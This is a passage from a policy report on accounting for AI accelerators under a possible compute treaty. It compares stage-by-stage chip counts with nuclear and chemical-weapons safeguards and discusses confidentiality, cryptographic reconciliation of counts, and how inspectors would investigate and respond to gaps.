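Another check compares the number of accelerators sold with the number whose owners can be identified. Epoch AI counts about 20.2 million accelerators, of which 3.36 million (one in six) belong to smaller companies or unknown owners.

Those 3.36 million accelerators are 336 times the target of 10,000, but most may belong to companies that bought them openly and drew little attention. The total is also an estimate, and a 1% error would add or remove 200,000 accelerators. The count therefore can't reveal a diversion near the target size, but it does show which accelerators inspectors would need to ask about first.

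Knowing who owns the chips also doesn't show where they are. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI has identified the data centres that house only 15% of the world's accelerators, about three million chips. Epoch AI looked only for sites large enough to verify from permits, company documents and satellite images. A fuller search would find more, though small sites employ fewer people and leave fewer public records.

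Not all of the 1.12 million accelerators that Epoch AI attributes to China are evidence of diversion. American chipmakers have received approval to sell about 880,000 less advanced chips there, including Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X, according to The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* (2026). These chips may not all have been delivered, but as the sales go ahead, an inspector who finds an H200 in China will need its serial number to tell whether it arrived legally.

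American officials have worried more about deliveries to Southeast Asia. *NVIDIA's Smuggling Problem Is Getting Worse* (Dent, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report in which a former State Department official expressed doubt about the volumes going there. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", but American authorities were already charging Nvidia customers with diversion. Nvidia now says it is strengthening its export controls and will require some AI data centres outside the United States to use a tracking tool.

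High volumes may have a lawful explanation. Chinese technology companies lease about 65% of data-centre capacity in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, The Korea Times reports. Deliveries to Johor would therefore look suspiciously high compared with demand from Malaysian companies even if every accelerator was still there, so comparing them with data-centre capacity would be fairer. In mid-November 2026, the United States issued rules that require overseas data centres serving customers in certain countries to identify the end users, which could help inspectors see how much of the demand is Chinese.

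### Chemical declarations that don't match

The Chemical Weapons Convention already relies on a comparison like the one between Taiwan and Malaysia. Countries declare how much of certain chemicals they imported from and exported to each other during the year, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) compares the declarations. The treaty divides the chemicals into three schedules, with those most closely linked to weapons in Schedule 1 and those with wider industrial uses in Schedules 2 and 3.

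OPCW (2025) reports that countries declared 807 transfers of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals above the reporting thresholds for 2023. Of these, 567 (70%) had discrepancies, and 89 countries were involved. Stimson Center's *Transfer Discrepancies in CWC Scheduled Chemicals Trade Flows* (2022) reports a similar rate for 2019, when 581 of 817 transfers (71%) had discrepancies. Because mismatches are so common, a mismatch alone is very weak evidence that anyone has diverted a chemical.

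Many discrepancies have mundane causes. OPCW's *Guidance for Completing the Transfer Discrepancies Reply Form* (2022) describes countries confusing tonnes with kilograms, or reading "1,500 tonnes" as 1.5 tonnes. A shipment that leaves in December and arrives in January creates a discrepancy in both years. Some exporters declare a country that the chemical only passed through, and some governments don't know about goods in their own free-trade zones. Others ask companies to report only transfers above a certain size, so they miss small transfers that add up to a declarable total. Chip exports through many small resellers could be left out of trade statistics in the same way.

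To resolve a discrepancy, the OPCW writes to both countries, which reply on a standard form. Each chooses a cause from a list, states how much of the difference that cause explains and corrects its figure if necessary. The OPCW then amends the declaration or, for a December shipment, deducts the amount from both years' discrepancies. A country may also reply that it has checked its data and found no error, and if both do so, the difference remains unexplained.

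In the guidance's example, one country declares exporting 55 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical and the other declares importing 20. The exporter then discovers that 20 of its 55 tonnes were a different chemical, so the discrepancy falls from 35 tonnes to 15. This is below the 30-tonne threshold, so the OPCW no longer treats it as a discrepancy, even though the remaining 15 tonnes are still unexplained. With a threshold of 10,000 accelerators, the same procedure could close a case with 9,000 still missing.

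Sender and recipient declarations match much more often for Schedule 1 chemicals. Countries declared 29 transfers for 2023, and both the sender and the recipient had notified and declared 28 of them. Such a small number of transfers is easier to track, but countries also notify the OPCW of each one instead of only reporting annual totals. A register of serial numbers would work much the same way for chips, and customs totals would then mainly be used to check for missing shipments.

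## Sharing production data without exposing trade secrets

Even an honest company has reason to withhold the figures used to account for chips, because many of those figures would be valuable to a rival or a customer.

### What the figures would give away

A foundry's wafer counts for each customer show how much of the foundry's capacity that customer has booked. AMD would like to know this about Nvidia, since the two compete for the same production lines. A rival could also infer from a sudden rise in wafers for an unfamiliar design that a new product was only months away.

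Memory makers worry more about inventory and prices. Lee and Yang (2021), in *South Korean chip firms to omit detailed data*, quote a source who said memory makers would lose more from such a leak than foundries would, because one memory design goes into many devices. A buyer who knows that a memory maker's warehouse is full can hold out for a lower price.

Yield is probably the most sensitive figure, because it largely determines what a chip costs to make. Epoch AI assumes a cost of $17,500 for a 5 nm wafer. If each wafer holds 62 dies, a good die costs about $400 at a 70% yield and $470 at 60%. A rival that knew a foundry's yield could estimate how far it would have to cut its prices to win a customer.

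Yield is also the figure that the foundry's balance needs most, because uncertainty about it does the most to raise the alarm threshold.

An inspector could calculate a foundry's yield even if it were left off the form. For example, if the foundry's wafers held 1,240,000 dies and it shipped 868,000 good ones, dividing the second number by the first gives a yield of 70%. A memory maker that saw how many accelerators a packaging plant shipped could work out the plant's losses in the same way. Companies therefore need some control over who sees the counts.

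### The 2021 request

The US government tested chipmakers' willingness to share such data in September 2021, during a global chip shortage. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Notice of Request for Public Comments* (2021) asked companies around the world to complete a questionnaire by 8 November. It asked sellers to name the top three customers for the products with the largest backlogs and estimate each customer's share of sales. It also asked about expansion plans, production times, and stocks of finished, unfinished and incoming goods.

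It didn't ask about yield, and it asked for stocks in days rather than units. Even complete answers would not have been enough to reconcile counts between stages, because "30 days of stock" can't be compared with a packaging plant's count of stacks.

Answering was voluntary, although Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said the government might use the Defense Production Act to force companies to comply. TSMC responded, "We will never provide our confidential client information", according to Caixin's *Top Chipmaker TSMC Rebuffs U.S. Request for Supply Chain Information* (2021). Taiwan's economics ministry said Taiwanese chipmakers wouldn't give up trade secrets without their customers' consent. One investor asked a Taiwanese court to stop TSMC from naming customers to foreign governments, according to SupplyChainBrain's *Top Global Chipmakers Resist Biden Bid for Supply Chain Data* (2021).

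Samsung said its contracts didn't allow it to disclose customer information, and the Israeli foundry Tower Semiconductor cited non-disclosure agreements (The Nation Thailand, *Samsung, SK hynix withhold key data*, 2021). Some people in China feared that the United States would use the answers to impose sanctions on Chinese companies (Taipei Times, 2021). Chip accounts would raise the same fear more directly, because they are meant to catch buyers who shouldn't have the chips.

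In the end the big chipmakers all answered, but left out what they considered most sensitive. TSMC filed privately on 5 November and named no customers. Taiwanese media reported that its answers included a sales forecast of $56.6 billion for the year, similar to one it had given investors in October. According to Kim, Kim and Jung's *Samsung and SK Ultimately Submit Semiconductor Data*, Samsung left out customers and inventory volumes and marked everything else confidential. SK Hynix reportedly gave its inventory by industry rather than by product. Hankyoreh's *S. Korean chipmakers submitted data to US, but left out sensitive information* (2021) says the US government had reportedly agreed to accept broad categories such as "automotive", "PC" and "mobile".

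The Commerce Department's *Results from Semiconductor Supply Chain Request for Information* (2022) called the quality of the data high. The department had received more than 150 responses, including from nearly every major chipmaker, and was following up with companies that had answered less fully. It published only combined figures, such as the median buyer's stock of the hardest-to-get chips, which fell from 40 days in 2019 to less than five in 2021.

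Data reported in broad categories can reveal a shortage but is little use for detecting diversion. If a memory maker reports only how many stacks it sold for "computers", an inspector can't compare that total with what one packaging plant received. Cross-checking requires the customer names that TSMC and Samsung withheld.

The companies might still cooperate with a treaty's inspectors. The 2021 request was a voluntary survey, and for TSMC and Samsung it came from a foreign government. Samsung said it objected to breaking its contracts, and new contracts could make an exception for inspectors.

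### Yield figures in exchange for subsidies

In 2023 the Commerce Department required companies seeking CHIPS Act subsidies for American factories to supply wafer numbers, yields and expected prices, according to the South Korean business site KED Global. Tom's Hardware's *Korean Chipmakers Say CHIPS Act Requirements Unacceptable* reports that South Korean companies complained this threatened their trade secrets. Guidance published by NIST, the US standards institute, made the government's spreadsheet template optional but still required a completed financial model.

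The subsidies gave companies a reason to disclose more than they had in 2021. But the additional disclosures were forecasts for planned factories, which reveal less than the measured yield of a product already on sale.

### Inspectors bound by secrecy

The simplest arrangement is to give an inspectorate the real figures and forbid it to pass them on. Nuclear inspection works this way. The IAEA's standard agreement with states requires the agency to protect commercial secrets and lets it share details only with its governing board and the staff who need them.

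For chemical weapons inspections, the U.S. Code's *Confidentiality of information* exempts companies' confidential data from freedom-of-information requests. The law has exceptions for the OPCW's staff, Congress and enforcement actions. The government can also disclose the data in the national interest, but must normally give notice first.

Protection is weaker for some of the most detailed reports. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Disclosure of confidential business information*, the advance notices that companies file before importing or exporting Schedule 1 chemicals don't count as confidential business information. These notices are the closest chemical equivalent to a register of individual accelerators, so the drafters of a chip agreement would need to specify how to protect such a register.

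The United States has long kept export licence applications secret, but the exceptions can be important. Under an earlier export law, quoted in the D.C. Circuit's *WI Proj Nuc Arms v. COMM* (2003), the Commerce Department had to withhold applications from the public unless it decided that releasing them was in the national interest. Congress can also request licence data under a 2018 law. Two lawmakers invoked that law in December 2025 to demand information about planned chip sales to China, according to the Office of Rep. Gregory Meeks (2025).

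In November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee published Nvidia's and AMD's licence data for each customer. It had decided that withholding the data was "contrary to the national interest", according to *House Drops Nvidia AI Chip License Records* (2026), from the conservative news site RedState. The records show that Tencent received approval for 150,000 chips. Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants* reports that Alibaba received approval for 75,000 of the roughly 950,000 it had sought. The disclosure let Alibaba's competitors see how large an expansion it had hoped for.

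Publishing the records may have been justified, but companies will remember that a regulator's promise of secrecy didn't bind the legislature. An international inspectorate wouldn't answer to one country's legislature. But some of its staff might come from countries with competing chipmakers, so it would be sensible to let them read yield data only at the factory, without taking copies.

### An auditor who publishes only the result

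Alternatively, the companies could give their records to an independent auditor. The auditor would calculate the gap and tell inspectors only whether it exceeded the alarm threshold.

The Census Bureau compiles American export statistics in a somewhat similar way, using confidential details that exporters file about each shipment. But *Confidentiality of Electronic Export Information*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, also allows customs and other agencies to use the filings for export control. Companies would more readily trust a chip auditor if auditing were its only job.

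Inspectors who received only a yes or no each quarter couldn't add up the gaps to look for slow diversion, so the auditor would also have to run the cumulative and sequential tests and publish the result of each.

Inspectors would also have to trust the auditor. To prevent a company from picking a "friendly" one, as allegedly happened in the Super Micro case, the inspectorate could choose the auditor. Alternatively, each side of a treaty could appoint its own auditor, and both would have to reach the same result.

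A loss of confidence in a third party can disrupt even honest companies. When packagers' checks stopped counting for some Chinese customers under the new American foundry rules in November 2026, TSMC and Samsung suspended some deliveries to Chinese customers while they applied for licences, according to a Financial Times report cited in Asianet Newsable's *TSMC, Samsung Reportedly Suspend Some Chip Deliveries To Chinese Customers*.

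### Comparing figures without showing them

Companies can replace the auditor with a cryptographic method called secure multi-party computation, which lets them calculate a result from their combined data without revealing the data to one another. *Privacy-Preserving Inconsistency Measurement* (2025) describes this method.

Suppose three memory makers (A, B and C) ship 50,000, 30,000 and 20,000 HBM stacks to one packaging plant, and the plant reports receiving 98,000. The gap is 50,000 + 30,000 + 20,000 − 98,000 = 2,000 stacks. The inspector wants to learn the gap without seeing the four counts used to calculate it.

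Each company first commits to its chip count. It calculates a code from the count and a long random number, then publishes the code. Nobody can work out the count from the code, and the company can't change the count later because it couldn't find another one that fits the code. Without the random number, a rival could calculate the code for every plausible count and see which one matched.

Each company then splits its number into four random parts, keeps one, and sends one to each of the other three companies. The parts add up to the original number once the thousands are dropped, so 2,050 counts as 50. The plant has to subtract 98, so it splits 902 (1,000 − 98) instead, which has the same effect.

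| Number to split | Part for A | Part for B | Part for C | Part for the plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 50 | 412 | 305 | 871 | 462 |
| B: 30 | 118 | 690 | 247 | 975 |
| C: 20 | 733 | 54 | 609 | 624 |
| Plant: −98, entered as 902 | 286 | 941 | 530 | 145 |
| Column total without thousands | 549 | 990 | 257 | 206 |

Apart from its own row, company A sees only the first column. The 118 it receives from B could be part of any number, so A learns nothing about B's shipments. Each company then publishes its column total. The totals add up to 2,002. Dropping the thousands leaves 2, which means 2,000 stacks are missing, enough for 250 Blackwell processors. A result of 998 would mean a surplus of 2,000 stacks.

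The method described so far works only if everyone follows the rules. If the plant published 204 instead of 206, the gap would disappear. *Over-Threshold Multiparty Private Set Intersection for Collaborative Network Intrusion Detection* (2025) explains that cryptographers call participants "semi-honest" if they follow the procedure but record everything they see. A plant that is stealing chips can't be expected to follow the procedure.

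To prevent this trick, the companies can also commit to every part, using commitments that others can add up without opening. The inspector combines the four commitments in the plant's column and checks whether they fit the published total, so 206 would pass and 204 would fail. The same check on each row shows whether a company's parts add up to the number it committed to at the start.

Companies can compare serial numbers using a related method called private set intersection. Suppose a packaging plant shipped accelerators 501, 502, 503 and 504, and the data centres report having 501, 502 and 504. Each side scrambles the serial numbers on its list with a secret key, then uses the same key to scramble the other side's already scrambled list. The order of the keys doesn't affect the result, so accelerator 501 gets the same code on both lists. The inspector finds one unmatched code on the plant's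 list and asks the plant which accelerator it belongs to. The inspector learns that 503 is missing without seeing the other serial numbers, but can still tell how many accelerators are on each list from its length.

Chip researchers have begun to consider such tools for other purposes. *SAFE-SiP* (2025), for example, proposes using multi-party computation to authenticate the chips within a single package. Baker and colleagues would prefer states to declare their AI computing using technologies that preserve confidentiality. However, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) concludes that privacy-preserving verification doesn't yet meet the standard a treaty would need. This may be too pessimistic for chip counts, because adding up a few totals is much simpler than checking how someone trained an AI model. But rival governments would still have to agree on software they both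 trust.

### False figures, small totals and competition law

The calculation can show that reports agree, but not that they are true. If a memory maker and a packaging plant both leave out the same 80,000 stacks, the gap will be zero whether or not the reports are encrypted. Inspectors would still need to check physical goods, and commitments can help. Suppose a foundry commits separately to the record of each of its 800 lots. The inspector chooses 60 at random, and the foundry has to open those records and show the wafers or explain where they went. The other 740 records stay secret. If 40 of the 800 were false, the sample would have a better than 95% chance of including at least one of them.

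An alarm would also force someone to look at the underlying records. Cryptography therefore reduces how often companies have to reveal their secrets, but it doesn't remove the need for inspectors bound to confidentiality.

Even an anonymous total can reveal too much if few companies contribute to it. Suppose a plant packages 424,000 accelerators for one designer and 10,000 for another. If inspectors publish the total of 434,000, the smaller designer can subtract its own 10,000 and learn how many its rival ordered. The gap between a supplier's count and a plant's count can also reveal secrets. If a memory maker shipped 100,000 stacks to a plant that has no other supplier, and it sees a gap of 2,000, it knows that the plant reported 98,000. When few companies are involved, only the inspector should receive the result, and published totals should combine several plants or appear after a delay.

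Competition law is another reason to keep the results from the companies. Authorities worry when rivals in a market with few sellers exchange current figures on output, stocks or prices, because they could use the figures to restrict supply together. In 2005, the memory makers Samsung and Hynix (now SK Hynix) pleaded guilty in the United States to fixing memory prices. If the three main HBM makers pooled their shipment figures every quarter, even for a treaty, each could see whether the others were holding back supply. A cryptographic comparison would hide the individual figures, but if it gave the makers their combined total, each could still work out its own market share. The companies would want competition authorities to approve the arrangement before they sent any data.

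## Investigating a gap

When a gap exceeds the alarm threshold, inspectors know that two sets of figures disagree, but not why. They should start with the checks that need only documents, because many mismatches have clerical causes and a factory visit is slower and more disruptive. A sensible order is:

1. the arithmetic, and the dates on which each company closed its books
2. goods in transit
3. the mix of products, and the conversion factors
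4. declared yield and scrap
5. a physical count of the stock
6. inspection of other sites, and teardown of suspect products

This order gives a thief time to hide a diversion. The company learns about the alarm as soon as inspectors ask their first question, and a thief could use the weeks of paperwork that follow to refill a warehouse. The IAEA lists borrowing material from another plant during an inspection as a known way to conceal a diversion. Inspectors should therefore seal the scrap store on the first day and copy the machine logs and every site's stock list, even if they don't study the copies until later.

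Nuclear operators who correct an entry in their accounts must identify the original entry. If chip companies followed the same rule, inspectors could see which figures a company had changed since the alarm.

### Two stocks of unsold chips

Nvidia designed the H20, a slower accelerator, for sale to China. When the United States restricted H20 exports in April 2025, Nvidia wrote down $1.9 billion of inventory it couldn't sell. Epoch AI divides that sum by the H20's production cost and gets 600,000 to 700,000 chips, the same range that others had reported independently.

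Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia finished about 69% of these chips between January and March 2025, or roughly 450,000 if the total was 650,000. Nvidia sold about 350,000 H20s that quarter. If it also made those H20s that quarter, it produced about 800,000 chips, and anyone comparing production with sales would think more than half had disappeared.

The write-down explains this gap. It lowers the stock's value in Nvidia's books, but the chips stay in the warehouse, so an analyst who estimated the stock from its value after the write-down would miss them again. An inspector would need the warehouse's list of serial numbers to establish that every chip is still there, because the estimate based on the write-down has a range of 100,000 chips.

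A gap like this reverses when the chips sell. AMD wrote down $800 million of its MI308X accelerators because of export restrictions, then reversed $360 million of the write-down in late 2025, when it received licences and sold some of the chips. AMD's sales that quarter included chips made about a year earlier. Epoch AI leaves these sales out of its later production estimates to avoid counting the same chips twice.

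The second stock was larger. Epoch AI cites a Reuters report that Nvidia had around 700,000 H200s at the end of 2025, probably to sell to Chinese customers once the United States approved the exports. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so the stock was about 70 times the target quantity of 10,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia made 45% of these chips in the third quarter. Comparing production with sales would therefore have shown a gap of about 315,000 chips in that quarter alone.

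Nvidia still expected to sell the H200s, so they should be included in its $8.8 billion stock of finished goods. At Epoch AI's estimated production cost, 700,000 H200s would make up about $2.45 billion of that. But the published figure isn't broken down by product, and without the press report an analyst could have mistaken the H200s for newer Blackwell processors. An inspector with Nvidia's own stock list could avoid this mistake and check a random sample of the listed serial numbers against the chips themselves.

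A proper stage balance includes closing stock, so neither stock would cause an alarm. They look like missing accelerators only when closing stock is left out.

### A gap of 20,000 accelerators

In the hypothetical quarter, the memory makers report shipping 3,472,000 HBM stacks, enough for 434,000 packages. Suppose the packaging plant now reports 396,640 good accelerators and the expected 17,360 failures, with no change in its stock of unused stacks or unfinished packages. That adds up to 414,000 packages, so 20,000 are missing, along with their 160,000 stacks. The alarm threshold for this balance is about 3,570.

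The table shows what the inspectors might find. All the figures are invented.

| Check | Finding | Stacks explained | Accelerators still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off dates | A memory maker closed its books a day late | 40,000 | 15,000 |
| Transit | More stacks on the way at the end of the quarter than at the start | 24,000 | 12,000 |
| Product mix | 8,000 accelerators had twelve stacks each, not eight | 32,000 | 8,000 |
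| Scrap | An outside test house held 1,000 unrecorded failures | 8,000 | 7,000 |
| Physical count | A second warehouse was missing from the stock list | 16,000 | 5,000 |

Invoices dated after the cut-off would confirm the first error, and the plant should record those 40,000 stacks as received in the next quarter. If it doesn't, the shipment was diverted.

For goods in transit, the freight company and the customs office have records that neither the memory maker nor the plant controls. Inspectors could list shipments without a matching receipt, as the IAEA does, and look for any that have been in transit longer than the route takes. A delivery address that isn't the plant's would be stronger evidence of diversion.

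The designer's parts list should show the product mix, and inspectors can open one package to confirm it. If the designer has never ordered a version with twelve stacks, the plant may have used the extra memory in undeclared accelerators.

Scrap is the easiest explanation for a dishonest plant to invent, so the 1,000 packages at the test house count as scrap only if they are there, they match the test records, and a sample fails again when inspectors retest it. If the plant says it has already destroyed them without a witness, the gap should stay open. Inspectors would treat a foundry's revised yield the same way and ask for the test logs. If a machine log shows more packages started than the plant declared, that would point to undeclared production.

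The physical count should take place at all the plant's sites on the same day, so that stock can't be moved from one site to another between counts. Inspectors should record surpluses as well as shortages. Finished accelerators without an entry in the register are better evidence of undeclared production than any missing part.

After these checks, 5,000 accelerators' worth of memory is still missing. The threshold of 3,570 no longer applies, because it allowed for uncertainty about how many packages had failed, and those failures have now been counted. Even a gap of 500 would therefore need an explanation.

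### Where the last 5,000 would appear

Five thousand packages contain 40,000 HBM stacks and 10,000 logic dies, and take up about 357 packaging wafers. Inspectors can narrow down the cause by checking which of these are also missing.

| Cause | HBM stacks | Good dies | Packaging wafers | Registered accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory maker overstated its shipments | 40,000 short | No gap | No gap | No gap |
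| Someone diverted loose stacks | 40,000 short | No gap | No gap | No gap |
| Plant secretly packaged declared dies | 40,000 short | 10,000 short | 357 short | No gap |
| Plant secretly packaged undeclared dies | 40,000 short | No gap | 357 short | No gap |
| Someone diverted finished accelerators | No gap | No gap | No gap | 5,000 short |

The first two rows are identical, so inspectors can't distinguish a bookkeeping error from stolen memory by counting parts. They would have to compare the memory maker's invoices with signed delivery notes and bank payments. The last row couldn't have caused this alarm, since the plant would have reported the accelerators before they disappeared. Their disappearance would create a gap between the plant's list of serial numbers and the server assembler's, or later, between the assembler's and a data centre's.

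The middle rows are harder to separate. A shortage of 10,000 dies is far too small to detect from an estimated yield, which has a standard error of 24,800 dies. Inspectors could detect it only if the foundry tested and counted the dies before shipping them. The plant also keeps its own count of packaging wafers, so inspectors would need to check that count against machine logs.

If inspectors can't explain the gap from documents, they can visit other factories or look for the accelerators themselves. Teardowns have shown that TSMC made dies in Huawei's processors, and with good records they could reveal much more. Inspectors could open a suspect accelerator and read the wafer number and position stored for each die. If the foundry listed a die as a failure, someone falsified the test result. If the foundry never declared the wafer, the die is evidence of undeclared production. If the accounts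 list the die as part of a registered accelerator, inspectors can ask that accelerator's registered holder how the die got to where they found it.

### Eight years at a plutonium fuel plant

Nuclear investigations have sometimes taken years. PNC, which ran the plutonium fuel factory in Tokai, noticed soon after the plant opened in 1988 that an unusual amount of powder was staying in the equipment. By 1994 the gap had reached 69 kg and the IAEA wanted PNC to cut open the sealed boxes, take out the powder and analyse it chemically, according to Lyman. PNC objected, and the dispute continued until the Nuclear Control Institute, an American campaign group, made the gap public that year. PNC then agreed to shut the plant for the $100 million clean-out. In November 1996 it announced that the gap was below 10 kg, which could still have been more than a significant quantity.

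The investigation ended more than two years after the public learned of the gap and more than eight years after the plant opened. The IAEA's detection goal is one month.

Other investigations have varied in length. In 2002 Euratom, the European nuclear inspectorate, found an "unacceptable" gap at a French plutonium plant in Cadarache and took about two years to accept the operator's explanation. At Thorp, the British plant with the broken pipe, the operator confirmed the leak about a month after its accountants noticed the odd figures.

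Lyman blames the long delays partly on the IAEA's reluctance to treat unresolved discrepancies as violations. At Tokai, though, the IAEA knew what measurement it wanted and couldn't get the operator to agree to it. Chip inspectors would have an easier technical job because HBM stacks don't stick to the inside of machines the way powder does. But they could wait just as long if a company refused to open its warehouse, so the original agreement should give them the right to a prompt physical count.

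### What an unresolved gap justifies

The mildest response to an unexplained gap is more inspection. Chip inspectors could double their visits, watch final test or require lot records for every shipment, which an honest plant could tolerate for a quarter or two. In nuclear safeguards, the IAEA usually reports to a state within 60 days of an inspection, listing any discrepancies and whether inspectors have resolved them. According to the IAEA's *Drawing safeguards conclusions*, it must also address these discrepancies before it reaches its yearly conclusion about the state.

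Suspending shipments puts more pressure on the company. The US "Red Flag" rule for some HBM exports already does this on a small scale. A treaty could likewise stop memory deliveries only to the plant with the gap, so other plants could keep working.

A formal finding of a violation is the most serious step. Carlson (2022), in *IAEA safeguards*, explains that the negotiators of the IAEA's standard safeguards agreement thought inspectors would rarely be able to prove diversion. They therefore allowed the IAEA's Board of Governors to report a state to the UN Security Council if the agency is "not able to verify that there has been no diversion". The Board must first give the state every reasonable opportunity to reassure it. A state that refuses to cooperate can be in violation for that reason alone.

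Even so, Carlson doesn't think the Board can treat every unanswered question as a diversion. He notes that international fact-finding usually requires a conclusion to be more likely than not. By 2022 the Board had made findings against six states: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. It made no finding against South Korea in 2004 or Egypt in 2005–08, although both had failed to declare nuclear material or activities and the Board considered the breaches very serious. Carlson points to poor training, weak regulators and misunderstandings in both countries.

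Inspectors can also say publicly what they don't know, without accusing anyone. The IAEA warned Iran in a January 2026 letter (quoted in IAEA, 2026) that without declarations, reports and access to the affected nuclear sites, it could not conclude that there had been no diversion. Iran replied that attacks and continuing threats had made normal inspections untenable.

For chips, an alarm alone would fall well short of Carlson's standard. Suppose one balance in 100 involves a large diversion, and the system has a 95% chance of detecting it and a 5% chance of a false alarm. Then 100 balances would produce about one real alarm and five false ones, so only one alarm in six would be real. If inspectors then used the document checks and the physical count to clear nine out of ten false alarms and no real ones, about two-thirds of the remaining alarms would be real. A formal finding might be reasonable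 at that point, but inspectors would need to know who was responsible, because a warehouse theft and a diversion ordered by a government could leave the same gap.

### The costs of accusing too soon and too late

The plant in the example makes about 32,000 accelerators a week. At the $31,000 to $50,000 apiece seen in smuggling cases, a week's suspension would delay $1.0 billion to $1.6 billion of sales over a gap worth $155 million to $250 million. An honest plant would recover most of these sales later, but some customers might go elsewhere, and a public accusation could hurt its business even if inspectors later withdrew it. For example, someone could have mistaken the 700,000 unsold H200s in Nvidia's stock for diverted chips and wrongly accused the company of losing them.

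The acceptable delay depends on the treaty's limit. If each Blackwell processor counts as 2.5 H100s, the 5,000 missing accelerators amount to 12,500 H100-equivalents. Under the earlier assumptions about training runs, and if the new owner could install them at once, they would reach a limit of 10²⁴ operations in less than a day and 10²⁵ in a little over nine days. A 60-day investigation would be far too slow for either limit. Reaching 10²⁷ would take about two and a half years, so a 60-day investigation would be easily fast enough, but one as long as the investigation at Tokai would not.

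Diplomacy also takes time, and Cochran doubts that the IAEA could get a report to the Security Council within a month. Enforcement of a chip treaty shouldn't have to wait for a formal finding. The treaty could require an automatic, temporary halt to memory deliveries if a plant refused a physical count or still had a large gap after 60 days. Under a limit as low as 10²⁴ or 10²⁵, the halt would have to begin within days, before inspectors could rule out most innocent explanations.

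Lyman argues that the IAEA should accept more false alarms in return for a better chance of detecting diversion, much as airline passengers accept sensitive security checks. The argument is stronger for chips if inspectors begin with documents, because a false alarm that ends with a corrected invoice takes a company a few days of clerical work. Inspectors could therefore set a lower threshold for asking questions, as long as they kept a much higher one for stopping shipments.
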